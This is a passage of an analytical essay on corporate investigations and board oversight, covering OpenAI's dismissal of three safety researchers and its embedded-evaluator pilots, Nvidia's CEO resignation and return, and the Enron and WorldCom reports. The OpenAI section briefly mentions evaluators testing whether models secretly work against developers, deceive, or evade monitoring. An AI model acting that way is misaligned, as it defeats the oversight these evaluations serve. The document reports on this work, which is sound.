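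On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied wrongdoing and warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. Each also posted a separate account on X, where OpenAI replied the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

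The table sets out the accounts. The researchers' columns give their own versions of what OpenAI told them, which the company has not confirmed.

| | OpenAI | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | All three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", more than once | OpenAI told him it was the way he communicated with METR | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property | OpenAI told her it was for accessing an executive's email |
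| Reply to the other side | It doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies of the time | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it | She had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it |
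| Details | It has not published what each person did | He heard no details of what he had said, or when | He invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns | She clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI told NPR, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. These statements are compatible, but they leave unclear whether Korbak's dealings with METR played any part.

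The three also responded to accusations that OpenAI hadn't made publicly. They denied being the source for an article in The Information about new model designs that could make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor. They said the article had hurt their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Balesni had been working with other companies on those limits. By his account, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it.

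Despite the dispute, the two sides share some goals. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion between its staff and outside researchers. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. This is little evidence of whether the dismissals were fair, since a company can agree with people's goals and still object to how they handled its information.

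### What is known of the internal investigation

OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had led to the dismissals, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) calls it an internal probe. It is unclear who ran the investigation, whether outside lawyers took part, how long it lasted or whether the directors saw the results. OpenAI has not published a report.

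Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. He said the company called him into a meeting with its head of safety and told him it no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni described an exit call. Neither man mentions being given a chance to answer specific allegations before the decision, though it isn't known whether anyone had questioned the three researchers earlier. They say they couldn't answer one allegation circulating inside OpenAI, about sharing a memo meant for the board, because nobody had raised it with them.

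WilmerHale had criticised OpenAI's old board for dismissing Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to respond. If the three researchers' accounts are accurate, the company treated them similarly less than three years later. Their accounts are one-sided, and because none of them agreed to an interview with NPR, nobody has publicly questioned them about the weak points. Nobody outside the company has tested OpenAI's account either.

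An employer has good reasons not to publish why it dismissed someone. Publishing the reasons may invite a defamation suit, and in this case the company might have to reveal the information it wanted to protect. But neither concern explains why it would withhold a written explanation from the employees themselves, who presumably know what they shared.

Much of the dispute should be easy to settle from records. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the three wrote that it was developing rules for the Hugging Face inquiry "in real time". An investigator could compare dated copies of the policies with Korbak's messages to METR. Wang says she twice asked the IT department to remove her access, and such requests normally leave a record. The board members and executives whom Balesni says he consulted could confirm or deny it. These checks don't require an opinion about AI safety, but both sides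 would have to trust whoever reads the files.

### Why this is a governance question

Companies often dismiss employees for mishandling confidential information, and whistleblower law probably doesn't cover the disclosures alleged here. The case still matters for governance because OpenAI controlled both the inquiry and the jobs of the people it depended on. OpenAI chose METR, agreed on what METR could examine, supplied the evidence and then dismissed the technical contact.

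That would be a concern even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for the dismissals. Outside investigators without legal powers depend on employees being willing to explain what the data mean and what is missing. METR's understanding improved each time it went back and asked for more. An employee who now gets the same request has to guess how much candour is safe, and will probably say less if unsure. Balesni and his colleagues made this argument in their letter.

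OpenAI could answer that it can't let outsiders in at all unless its staff follow the rules about what to share. This is a serious point, because a company with secrets worth billions will give outsiders access more readily if it trusts the employees who deal with them, and employees who handle sensitive contacts have more opportunities to do harm than most. But it is an argument for precise written rules and a fair process for enforcing them. The three researchers urged OpenAI to write such rules for how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

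METR is badly placed to help resolve the dispute. It probably knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It had confidentiality obligations and an interest in further access to OpenAI, so its silence isn't evidence for either side.

### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. He was following Anthropic, which had announced a similar programme. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back away from this promise, or from METR altogether.

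It didn't drop METR. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced pilot programmes with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Within that run, it can set its own priorities. A test of OpenAI's monitoring systems is also planned.
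- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of what it learns.

This is more access than METR had in August, and for longer, but still far less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

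OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards yet exist for such programmes and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Korbak was unconvinced and called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a position between the two. He welcomes the programme because OpenAI created it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord technology leaders had signed at the White House and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI has called this a first phase and could still expand the access, but as of late November it had not delivered what Altman promised.

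The publication terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo are better than those for a typical law-firm review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The terms are stricter for interviews. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

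This rule may do little harm when the question is about a model, because Apollo can often run a test or look at the training data. It would be a much greater obstacle to investigating a governance breakdown. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning in an unrecorded meeting, Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI agreed that it was true.

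## Nvidia, 2026: a chief executive's resignation and return

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November 2026. Nvidia designs the chips that much of the AI industry runs on, and because its shares trade on Nasdaq, it had four business days to report the resignation. OpenAI's shares didn't trade publicly when its board dismissed Altman, so it had no duty to explain itself to the stock market. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation the next morning without giving a reason. The directors took him back twelve days after he left, before the lawyer they had hired to investigate had finished.

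### From the first statement to the reinstatement

That autumn, journalists reported that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Jensen Huang. The reports were about his relationship with Alice Huang, who isn't related to him. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (YAC News, 2026) cites people who say US intelligence officials concluded in 2025 that she was passing information to the Chinese government. Jensen Huang says he doesn't believe she is a Chinese asset.

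On 8 November, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation, which a committee of independent directors would oversee with outside lawyers. In the same statement, the directors said they had "no reason to believe" that national security or company secrets had been compromised, and that they had confidence in Huang. In an email to employees that day, published as NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company*, Huang apologised for being unfaithful to his wife and promised to cooperate.

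Two days later, Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. The board then had no chair, and the company had no compliance chief (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*).

Huang resigned as chief executive, president and director on 11 November. The board had been preparing to oust him, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). President Trump had urged him to stay, according to a New York Times report described in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang’s Resignation* (2026). In its announcement, Nvidia named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive and made Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, its first chair. It thanked Huang for his "immeasurable contributions" and didn't mention the investigation.

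On 17 November Huang said he was willing to return (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang says he's willing to return to Nvidia*). The board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him in all three positions, and Jones remained chair.

### The investigator and the committee

Nvidia named its investigator within two days, but it has not named the directors on the committee that Kim reports to. YAC News, a campaigning outlet, also pointed out on 13 November that the company hadn't disclosed who set the scope of the inquiry or whether it would publish the findings. On 23 November Nvidia said the investigation would "proceed to conclusion", but it didn't promise a public report and hasn't published one.

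The scope matters because the board described the investigation's subject as the reported foreign intelligence effort. *Nvidia keeps its Jensen Huang probe open as Congress calls him in* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Reuters as also reporting a relationship between Huang and an employee. Kim could investigate the intelligence question thoroughly without examining whether Huang had followed Nvidia's rules on relationships at work. He might also not be asked to find out whether and when Huang told the directors about his relationship with a customer's executive. For governance, that question matters more, because a board can't manage a conflict of interest it doesn't know about.

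YAC News raises doubts about two directors. Jones sits on the two board committees that normally handle complaints and investigations, and in June he held Nvidia shares worth about $1.5 billion. Stephen Neal, the lead independent director, is senior counsel at Cooley, the law firm that incorporated Nvidia in 1993. Nvidia's general counsel was a partner there for 20 years. It is unclear whether either man is on the committee. Jones's shares could make him reluctant to lose a chief executive whom investors value, but they also give him a strong reason to find out about a security problem. His 33 years on the board with Huang are probably a greater concern than his shares.

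The unanimous vote on 23 November creates a problem whoever the committee's members are. Unless they did not vote, the people overseeing Kim have already declared themselves satisfied with Huang's candour. If Kim finds that Huang misled the board, they will have to accept that they were wrong. OpenAI's board also took Altman back, after five days, before anyone had investigated.

### What the board relied on

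The directors gave two reasons for their decision. After "a series of discussions and meetings" with Huang, they were satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. They were also confident that his return posed no risk to national security, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government". They didn't cite anything Kim had found.

The first ground is weak. Directors can't learn much about whether someone is candid by talking to him unless they can compare his answers with his messages and with what other people say, and the directors had hired Kim to make that comparison.

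The second is more reasonable, because directors can't normally see intelligence files and have to ask people who can. But Nvidia didn't identify the officials or say whether they had put anything in writing. Trump said the board had asked him for assurance on national security (Stanciuc, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return*, 2026). He also said he had "convinced" the directors to reinstate Huang (ABC News, *'I made the deal'*, 2026). Both may be true, but a board that asks for a security assessment should get it from someone who isn't also lobbying for a result.

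Trump's reasons were partly economic. He called Huang's return essential for the company and the economy (Horsley, Bond and Kurtzleben, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether the fall in Nvidia's share price had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term" (Gioino, *'Totally involved'*, 2026). The day after Huang resigned, the shares were 30.5% below their October record, though broader worries about AI valuations had contributed to the fall (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO*, 2026).

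It is also doubtful that the government had finished investigating. Trump told CNBC on 23 November that "a very thorough investigation" had shown that Huang used bad judgement in "somewhat unrelated incidents" but did nothing wrong, according to the transcript in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, he had said the FBI was investigating the two Huangs' romantic and business ties. On the day of the reinstatement, Nvidia promised to cooperate with "ongoing government investigations". On 3 December, Trump wrote that the federal investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise". One agency may have finished while others continued, but nobody has published a finding from any of them.

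The board also made different claims about security in its two statements. On 8 November the directors said they had no reason to believe that secrets had been compromised. On 23 November they said only that reinstating Huang posed no risk. Nvidia could have lost secrets in 2025 and still face no further danger from his return, so we can't tell whether the directors still hold their earlier view.

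### What a listed company must disclose

US-listed companies report major events to the SEC on Form 8-K, in most cases within four business days. Item 5.02 of the form covers directors and senior executives. Its main requirements are:

| Event | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| A chief executive resigns, retires or is dismissed | The fact and the date |
| A director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, or is removed for cause | The circumstances, plus any letter the director has written about them |
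| A director leaves for another reason | The fact and the date |
| The board appoints a chief executive | The person's name, start date, career, family ties to other directors and executives, personal interest in the company's larger transactions, and main pay terms |
| The board appoints a director | The date, committee seats, any arrangement behind the appointment, and similar information about transactions and pay |

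Only the second row deals with reasons, and it is narrow, because directors who want a chief executive to leave over his private life don't necessarily disagree with him about the company's operations or policies. The rules for a return are no more demanding, since a board that reappoints someone doesn't have to explain what has changed or what it checked.

Nvidia filed its notice at 8:52 a.m. on 12 November, according to secwatch.observer's *Jensen Huang resigns as NVIDIA CEO* (2026). The same rule required the company to report the planned retirement of its chief accounting officer, which it did in April (Nvidia, 2026). The rule therefore did not entitle investors to more explanation of Huang's departure than of a routine retirement.

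A company can volunteer more, as Nvidia did when the director Ellen Ochoa resigned in July 2025. Nvidia (2025) reported that she had personal reasons and no disagreement with the company. There is an innocent explanation for the lack of such a statement about Huang. US securities law forbids misleading statements but is much less strict about silence where a company has no duty to speak. With an investigation under way, a careful lawyer would advise the board not to give a reason that Kim might later contradict.

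A broader Nasdaq rule requires listed companies to promptly publish information likely to affect their share price. It leaves them considerable discretion and doesn't require a board to publish an investigator's terms of reference or findings. Investors quickly learned that Huang had resigned and who had replaced him. They know about the investigation and the government's input only through press releases whose contents Nvidia largely chose.

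### What shareholders can demand

Nvidia is a Delaware corporation, so its shareholders, even small ones, can inspect company records under section 220 of the state's corporate law if they have a proper purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if the shareholder has a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which means some evidence but not proof. If the company refuses or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to order an inspection. In 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld such an order against Nvidia, in a case brought by shareholders who suspected it of misleading investors about sales to cryptocurrency miners.

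Until 2025 the law didn't define the "books and records" that shareholders could see. Judges usually started with formal board documents, but they could order a company to produce emails if its directors had done important business that way. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21, which replaced this flexible approach with a list. It includes:

- the company's charter and bylaws;
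- recent annual financial statements, records of shareholder meetings and communications to shareholders;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action they took;
- materials that the board or a committee received in connection with its actions;
- questionnaires that directors and officers fill in about their independence.

A shareholder must now describe their purpose and the records they want with "reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. A judge can order the company to produce other records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential. If a company lacks records such as minutes, a judge can order it to produce their functional equivalent.

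Even under the narrower law, an Nvidia shareholder could ask for the minutes of the meetings at which the directors accepted Huang's resignation and took him back, any document they received about the government's input, and the independence questionnaires of Jones, Neal and the committee's members. The shareholder usually could not get Huang's messages to individual directors. If an official gave the government's assurance by telephone, the only record of it might be a sentence in the minutes.

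A written report from Kim to the committee could fall within the list, but Nvidia would almost certainly claim attorney-client privilege. Courts can override that privilege if shareholders show good cause, as the Delaware Supreme Court did in 2014 when it let Walmart's shareholders see privileged documents about an internal bribery investigation. The exception is narrow, and it doesn't help shareholders if the lawyers never write a report. Delaware has tied shareholders' rights more closely to formal documents, which gives boards another reason to prefer oral briefings.

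A contested Section 220 demand can also take many months. The process is mostly private, and the company can insist that the shareholder keep the records confidential, so someone may already have made a demand about Huang without the public knowing.

### The Senate hearing

Congress moved faster. Members of two House committees interviewed Huang in private on 1 December and interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). On 3 December Huang testified in public for three hours before the Senate Banking Committee.

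He apologised for falling short of "the standards expected of everyone at Nvidia". He repeated that he doesn't believe Alice Huang is a Chinese asset, and said the government had never given him a defensive briefing, a warning that intelligence officers give to people they think a foreign service is targeting. If he received no briefing, and if officials did reach their conclusion about her in 2025, the government would have failed by leaving the head of a strategically vital company uninformed for months. Nvidia's board later accepted the same government's reassurance.

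Huang also said that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers through a complicated supply chain. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang told the senators, "I made statements that were truthful," as quoted in Bell's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* (2026).

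His acknowledgement of the smuggling helps anyone assessing Nvidia's board, which set up a National Security and Export Control Committee in November and began looking for a chief compliance officer. The directors can now ask Huang what changed his mind and when. Item 5.02 would not have required him to tell investors any of this.

The senators had called a hearing on export controls, and Warren said the main questions weren't about Huang's private life. That was a sensible choice for a committee concerned with national security, but it meant that the witness was Huang and not the directors. Only the directors can explain why they expressed confidence in him on 8 November, accepted his resignation three days later and then took him back. Some lawmakers have called for subpoenas to make them testify.

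The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also demanded that Nvidia preserve every relevant record, "no matter how tangential" the company might consider it, according to Hendrix's transcript. The demand could prove more useful than the three hours of testimony, because Kim, federal investigators and shareholders may all need those records, and some of them will wait months for access.

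## Enron and WorldCom, 2001–04: law-firm reports published in full

Two decades before the OpenAI review, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, a predecessor of WilmerHale, investigated two of the largest corporate frauds in US history, at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Each time it worked for a committee of the company's board, as WilmerHale did for OpenAI's, but the public could read the full Enron and WorldCom reports. An earlier, much smaller inquiry at Enron by a different law firm had failed badly.

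### Enron's first inquiry

Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed investment partnerships that bought assets from Enron and did other deals with it, so he had an interest on both sides. In August 2001, after the chief executive resigned unexpectedly, Sherron Watkins, who worked in Fastow's group, wrote an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, saying she was nervous that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She soon identified herself and met with Lay for about an hour.

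Watkins wanted independent lawyers and auditors to investigate. She advised against using Vinson & Elkins (V&E), Enron's regular law firm, which had given legal opinions on some of the deals. "Can't use V&E due to conflict," she wrote, in a passage quoted by AccessWDUN. Lay and the general counsel, James Derrick, hired the firm anyway. Derrick was a former partner there, CNN/Money (2002) reported.

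They had reasons. Derrick later said that he and Lay saw the drawback, but thought a firm that knew the deals would work faster. It would only have to decide whether Enron needed a full investigation by independent lawyers and accountants. A quick first look at a complaint is sensible in principle, but the terms made this one almost useless. Baird and Picker (2002), in *Understanding Enron's Transactions II*, reproduce the firm's letter of 15 October 2001, which sets out what it had agreed with Derrick:

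- no "second guessing" of the accounting advice from Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen;
- no detailed analysis of every transaction;
- no interviews with former employees or outsiders, except two Andersen partners;
- one question to answer, which was whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a wider investigation.

The question of whether Watkins had raised anything new was badly chosen, because her main complaint was that Enron had accounted wrongly for deals that Andersen already knew about. The lawyers could therefore report that she had not, even if she was right.

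The ban on second-guessing Andersen visibly weakened the investigation. Enron could keep an entity's debts off its books only if an outside investor had put in at least 3% of the entity's assets and kept that money at risk. Fastow and the chief accounting officer told the lawyers that Fastow's partnership had already got back at least as much as it put into several of these entities, known as the Raptors. That was an obvious reason to consult an accountant who hadn't approved the deals, but the lawyers instead recorded that Andersen was "comfortable".

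Vinson & Elkins was also reviewing matters in which it had taken part. One of Watkins's concerns was that Enron had told investors too little about the partnerships, and the law firm had advised on those disclosures. Its lawyers noted that Enron usually gave them only a short time to comment on the disclosures.

The firm concluded that the facts didn't warrant a wider investigation, though it warned that the "bad cosmetics" of the deals created a serious risk of bad publicity and lawsuits. Its letter was dated one day before Enron announced a $544 million charge connected with one of Fastow's partnerships, and Enron was bankrupt within seven weeks of the announcement.

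### The Powers report

Enron's board set up a special committee on 28 October 2001 to investigate the partnerships. William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, joined the board that month to lead the committee, and Wilmer served as its counsel. The committee's *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) runs to about 200 pages. It became public on 2 February 2002, two months after Enron filed for bankruptcy, and CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) linked to the full text.

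Powers and colleagues found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships and that other employees had also profited improperly. Many of the deals had no real business purpose. In the Raptor deals, for example, Enron appeared to have insured its investments against losses, but the entity that was supposed to pay depended mostly on Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Such deals allowed Enron to overstate its earnings by almost $1 billion over about a year.

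Their findings on the directors are the most useful for comparison with OpenAI. The board knew about Fastow's conflict of interest and approved it, relying on senior executives to check each deal, but these checks were much weaker than the directors believed. In October 2000 Fastow told the board's finance committee that Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, reviewed every transaction. Skilling told the investigators he'd had little or no role in individual deals. The minutes list him as present, but he said he might not have been in the room when Fastow spoke.

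Readers can judge this episode for themselves because the investigators gave the date, the words in the minutes and Skilling's answer. OpenAI's committee published nothing as specific, and Murati's similar account of Altman and the safety review came out only in Musk's lawsuit.

The investigators also blamed the directors. The board's annual reviews of the deals were only brief presentations by management, and nobody asked Fastow how much he was earning from the partnerships until October 2001, after journalists had taken an interest.

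Both law firms had examined the forms managers used to approve each deal. Vinson & Elkins concluded from them that Enron had generally followed its procedures. Wilmer's team found that some forms were missing or unsigned, that managers had closed some deals before completing the paperwork, and that the boxes confirming compliance were printed already ticked. Powers and colleagues judged that the outcome of the Vinson & Elkins review had been "largely predetermined by the scope and nature of the investigation".

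The Powers Report acknowledged the benefit of hindsight and was not based on a full inquiry into Vinson & Elkins's review. Nearly all the Raptor deals were complete by the time Watkins wrote, so a better review in August could not have prevented them, though the directors might have learned the truth some weeks earlier. Readers can still see why the review failed, because Vinson & Elkins wrote down its scope and its witnesses. WilmerHale's 2024 findings can't be checked in the same way because they were not written down.

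The Powers committee disclosed the limits of its investigation. It couldn't compel anyone to talk, and Fastow and two other central figures refused to answer most or all of its questions. Watkins declined too. The committee saw only some of Andersen's working papers and none of the partnerships' files, and it warned that the missing evidence could change its conclusions. The board hadn't asked it to explain the bankruptcy, or to examine share sales by insiders or the management of employees' pension savings.

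The committee's membership was a further weakness. One of its three members, Herbert Winokur, had sat on the board and its finance committee during the deals. The investigators stated that the passages judging the board were the views of the other two members alone. That was honest, but it would have been better to leave Winokur off. John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, raised the same concern three days after publication at the hearing *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), though he called the report "a devastating document". The House committee's chairman, Billy Tauzin, said the findings matched those of his own staff, who had the power to subpoena witnesses.

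### Three inquiries into WorldCom

WorldCom announced in June 2002 that it had misreported $3.85 billion of costs, mostly fees for carrying calls over other companies' networks. It should have deducted these costs from profits immediately, but its accountants had recorded them as long-term assets. Further investigation raised the total of false or unsupported entries to more than $9 billion. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had left in April, and the board dismissed the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, when the fraud came to light.

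Three investigators, each appointed by a different body, then worked on the same failure. The board's special committee published its findings in *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003). The bankruptcy court had an examiner, former US Attorney General Dick Thornburgh, whose role was to investigate the failed company on the court's behalf without taking over its management. In a separate lawsuit by the SEC, another court appointed former SEC chairman Richard Breeden as corporate monitor, to watch over the company and recommend reforms.

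| | Special committee | Bankruptcy examiner | Corporate monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointer | WorldCom's board, on 21 July 2002 | The bankruptcy court, on 6 August 2002 | A federal district court, on 3 July 2002, with WorldCom's consent |
| Main task | Explain the accounting fraud and any related matters it chose | Investigate fraud and mismanagement, and identify people the company could sue | Oversee reform of the company |
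| Powers | Full access to company files, but no power over outsiders | Access to company files, including privileged ones, and subpoenas through the court | The company had to adopt his recommendations unless the judge excused it |
| Publication | One report of about 340 pages, dated 31 March 2003 and released on 9 June | Reports in November 2002, June 2003 (over 210 pages) and January 2004 (over 380 pages) | A report of 149 pages in August 2003 |
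| Main finding on the board | The outside directors didn't know of the fraud, but were passive and deferred to Ebbers | The directors approved huge deals and loans without proper information, and the company could sue them | The directors gave Ebbers almost unlimited power |

The special committee's three members were new to the board. One of them, Nicholas Katzenbach, another former Attorney General, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) that he had joined as an "independent watchdog". The three members kept Wilmer, the law firm that the old board's audit committee had hired, even though the investigation covered the audit committee's own performance. Unlike at OpenAI, a court reviewed the choice. Wilmer had to disclose that it also represented the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, and the bank's best-known telecoms analyst, in matters relating to WorldCom, and the bankruptcy court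 approved the firm knowing this.

Wilmer's lawyers and their accountants reviewed nearly two million pages of documents, copied about 50 computers, and interviewed 13 former directors and about 122 current and former employees. They also invited all WorldCom's staff to report irregularities, and a number did. Like the Enron investigators, they struggled to get the central figures to talk. Ebbers, Sullivan and Andersen's auditors all refused to be interviewed.

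### Where the investigators agreed

All three described a board that Ebbers dominated. Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that the outside directors knew about the fraud or had received information that should have revealed it. But the audit committee had met for as little as three to five hours a year, and directors had little contact with employees below senior management. The board also let Ebbers borrow more than $400 million from the company, directly or through guarantees, to support his personal investments. Beresford and colleagues called this "a 19-month sequence of terrible decisions".

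Thornburgh (2003), in *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner*, reported that the directors approved several acquisitions worth billions of dollars after discussions of half an hour or less, without receiving any papers. WorldCom agreed to buy Intermedia, an internet and telephone company, for $6 billion after 60 to 90 minutes of checks and a 35-minute telephone meeting. Some directors had at most two hours' notice. One director later said that "God himself could not have made the decision in one day," but nobody had objected at the time.

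Breeden (2003) wrote in *Restoring Trust* that "there were no checks and balances" at WorldCom, rather than ones that worked poorly. One of his 78 recommendations required the directors to meet the chief financial officer and the general counsel at least once a year without the chief executive. This would have suited OpenAI's old board, because such meetings give directors another source to compare with what the chief executive tells them.

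The agreement is less impressive because the three did not work separately. Thornburgh's team took part in 62 of the special committee's interviews, and Breeden was also closely involved in the committee's work. This avoided a lot of duplication, but it also meant they shared many witnesses and gaps.

### What only one investigator found

Thornburgh's separate mandate was most valuable on Salomon. The special committee had left WorldCom's relations with Wall Street analysts to him, and Wilmer said it had not investigated its other clients. In *Third and Final Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner*, Thornburgh (2004) found that Salomon had repeatedly let Ebbers buy large numbers of shares in companies that were about to be listed. Such shares often jumped in price, and Ebbers made more than $12 million on them.

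In June 1996 Salomon made its first large allocation to Ebbers, of 200,000 shares in a telephone company called McLeod. No other individual customer got more than 47,500. Two months later Ebbers hired Salomon for a WorldCom merger. The bank had been asking for such work for more than a year, and it went on to earn over $100 million in fees from WorldCom. Nobody admitted to an exchange of favours, but Thornburgh found the circumstantial evidence persuasive.

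Thornburgh also examined a tax scheme that the accounting firm KPMG had designed. WorldCom's parent company charged its subsidiaries more than $20 billion, mostly for its managers' "foresight", and so probably avoided hundreds of millions of dollars in state taxes. Thornburgh thought that the scheme was legally weak and that WorldCom might have a claim against KPMG, which had since become its auditor.

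He went further than the special committee on the directors because his job was to identify whom the company could sue. He concluded that WorldCom had claims against all its former directors over the loans to Ebbers. Those who had voted for the Intermedia deal could also face a claim. Ebbers and Sullivan had committed WorldCom to revised terms in February 2001 without the board's approval, and the directors accepted them afterwards. He didn't recommend suing the audit committee over the accounting fraud, which fits the special committee's view that the directors hadn't known of it.

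In August 2002, early in his work, Breeden reported to the board that Stiles Kellett, the chairman of its compensation committee, had leased a company jet under a private arrangement with Ebbers. The special committee later judged that the price was below the market rate. Kellett, who had helped approve the loans to Ebbers, left the board after Breeden's report.

In the special committee's report, Beresford and colleagues described the lease and listed the subjects they had left to Thornburgh. But if theirs had been the only report, the public would have learned much less about the banks and the tax scheme.

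### Why these reports could become public

Bankruptcy removed most of the usual reasons for secrecy. A healthy company worries that a critical report will frighten investors and help people sue it. WorldCom's shareholders had already lost almost everything, and its creditors stood to gain if the investigators identified banks, auditors or former executives who could be made to pay. Thornburgh also had to report to the court, so the company couldn't choose to keep his findings private.

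Prosecutors and SEC staff were also learning the facts themselves. They attended a number of the special committee's interviews, and four former employees pleaded guilty. The company would have gained little by withholding from the public what it had already shown the government. But at prosecutors' request, the special committee didn't interview three people and limited its questions to two others. Thornburgh (2003) also told the Senate that he had held back some findings because the agencies feared that publishing them could harm their cases.

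New directors also made publication easier, because they could criticise their predecessors harshly without criticising themselves. WorldCom replaced its entire board, according to the magazine CFO. The company had taken the name MCI and wanted customers to believe that it had changed. MCI (2003) announced the special committee's findings itself, with a statement from Katzenbach on the board's behalf.

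However, new leaders can be too generous about the company they have taken over. On the day of that announcement, the chief executive, Michael Capellas, said that nobody "even arguably associated with the past wrongdoing" still worked there, according to eWeek's *WorldCom Woes Hit Users*. The general counsel, Michael Salsbury, and the treasurer, Susan Mayer, resigned the next day. News On 6 reports that Thornburgh had criticised both of them. His criticism doesn't mean that either took part in the fraud, and he later found that Ebbers and Sullivan had misled Salsbury about the Intermedia deal. But Capellas had declared the problem solved before the company had dealt with the examiner's findings.

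This explanation fits Enron less well. Its board commissioned the Powers investigation five weeks before the bankruptcy and put a sitting director on the committee. WorldCom's old audit committee also hired Wilmer before that company went bankrupt. Bankruptcy helps explain why the public could read the results, but companies were willing to start serious investigations without it.

### How much a solvent AI company could copy

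An AI company that is doing well has a share price or a valuation to defend. It often still has the same chief executive, and this difference may matter more. Beresford and colleagues found that WorldCom's finance staff had kept quiet because they thought they would lose their jobs if they objected to Sullivan's orders. Sullivan and Ebbers had left by the time Wilmer's lawyers questioned the staff, whereas Altman was already back in charge when OpenAI's employees spoke to WilmerHale.

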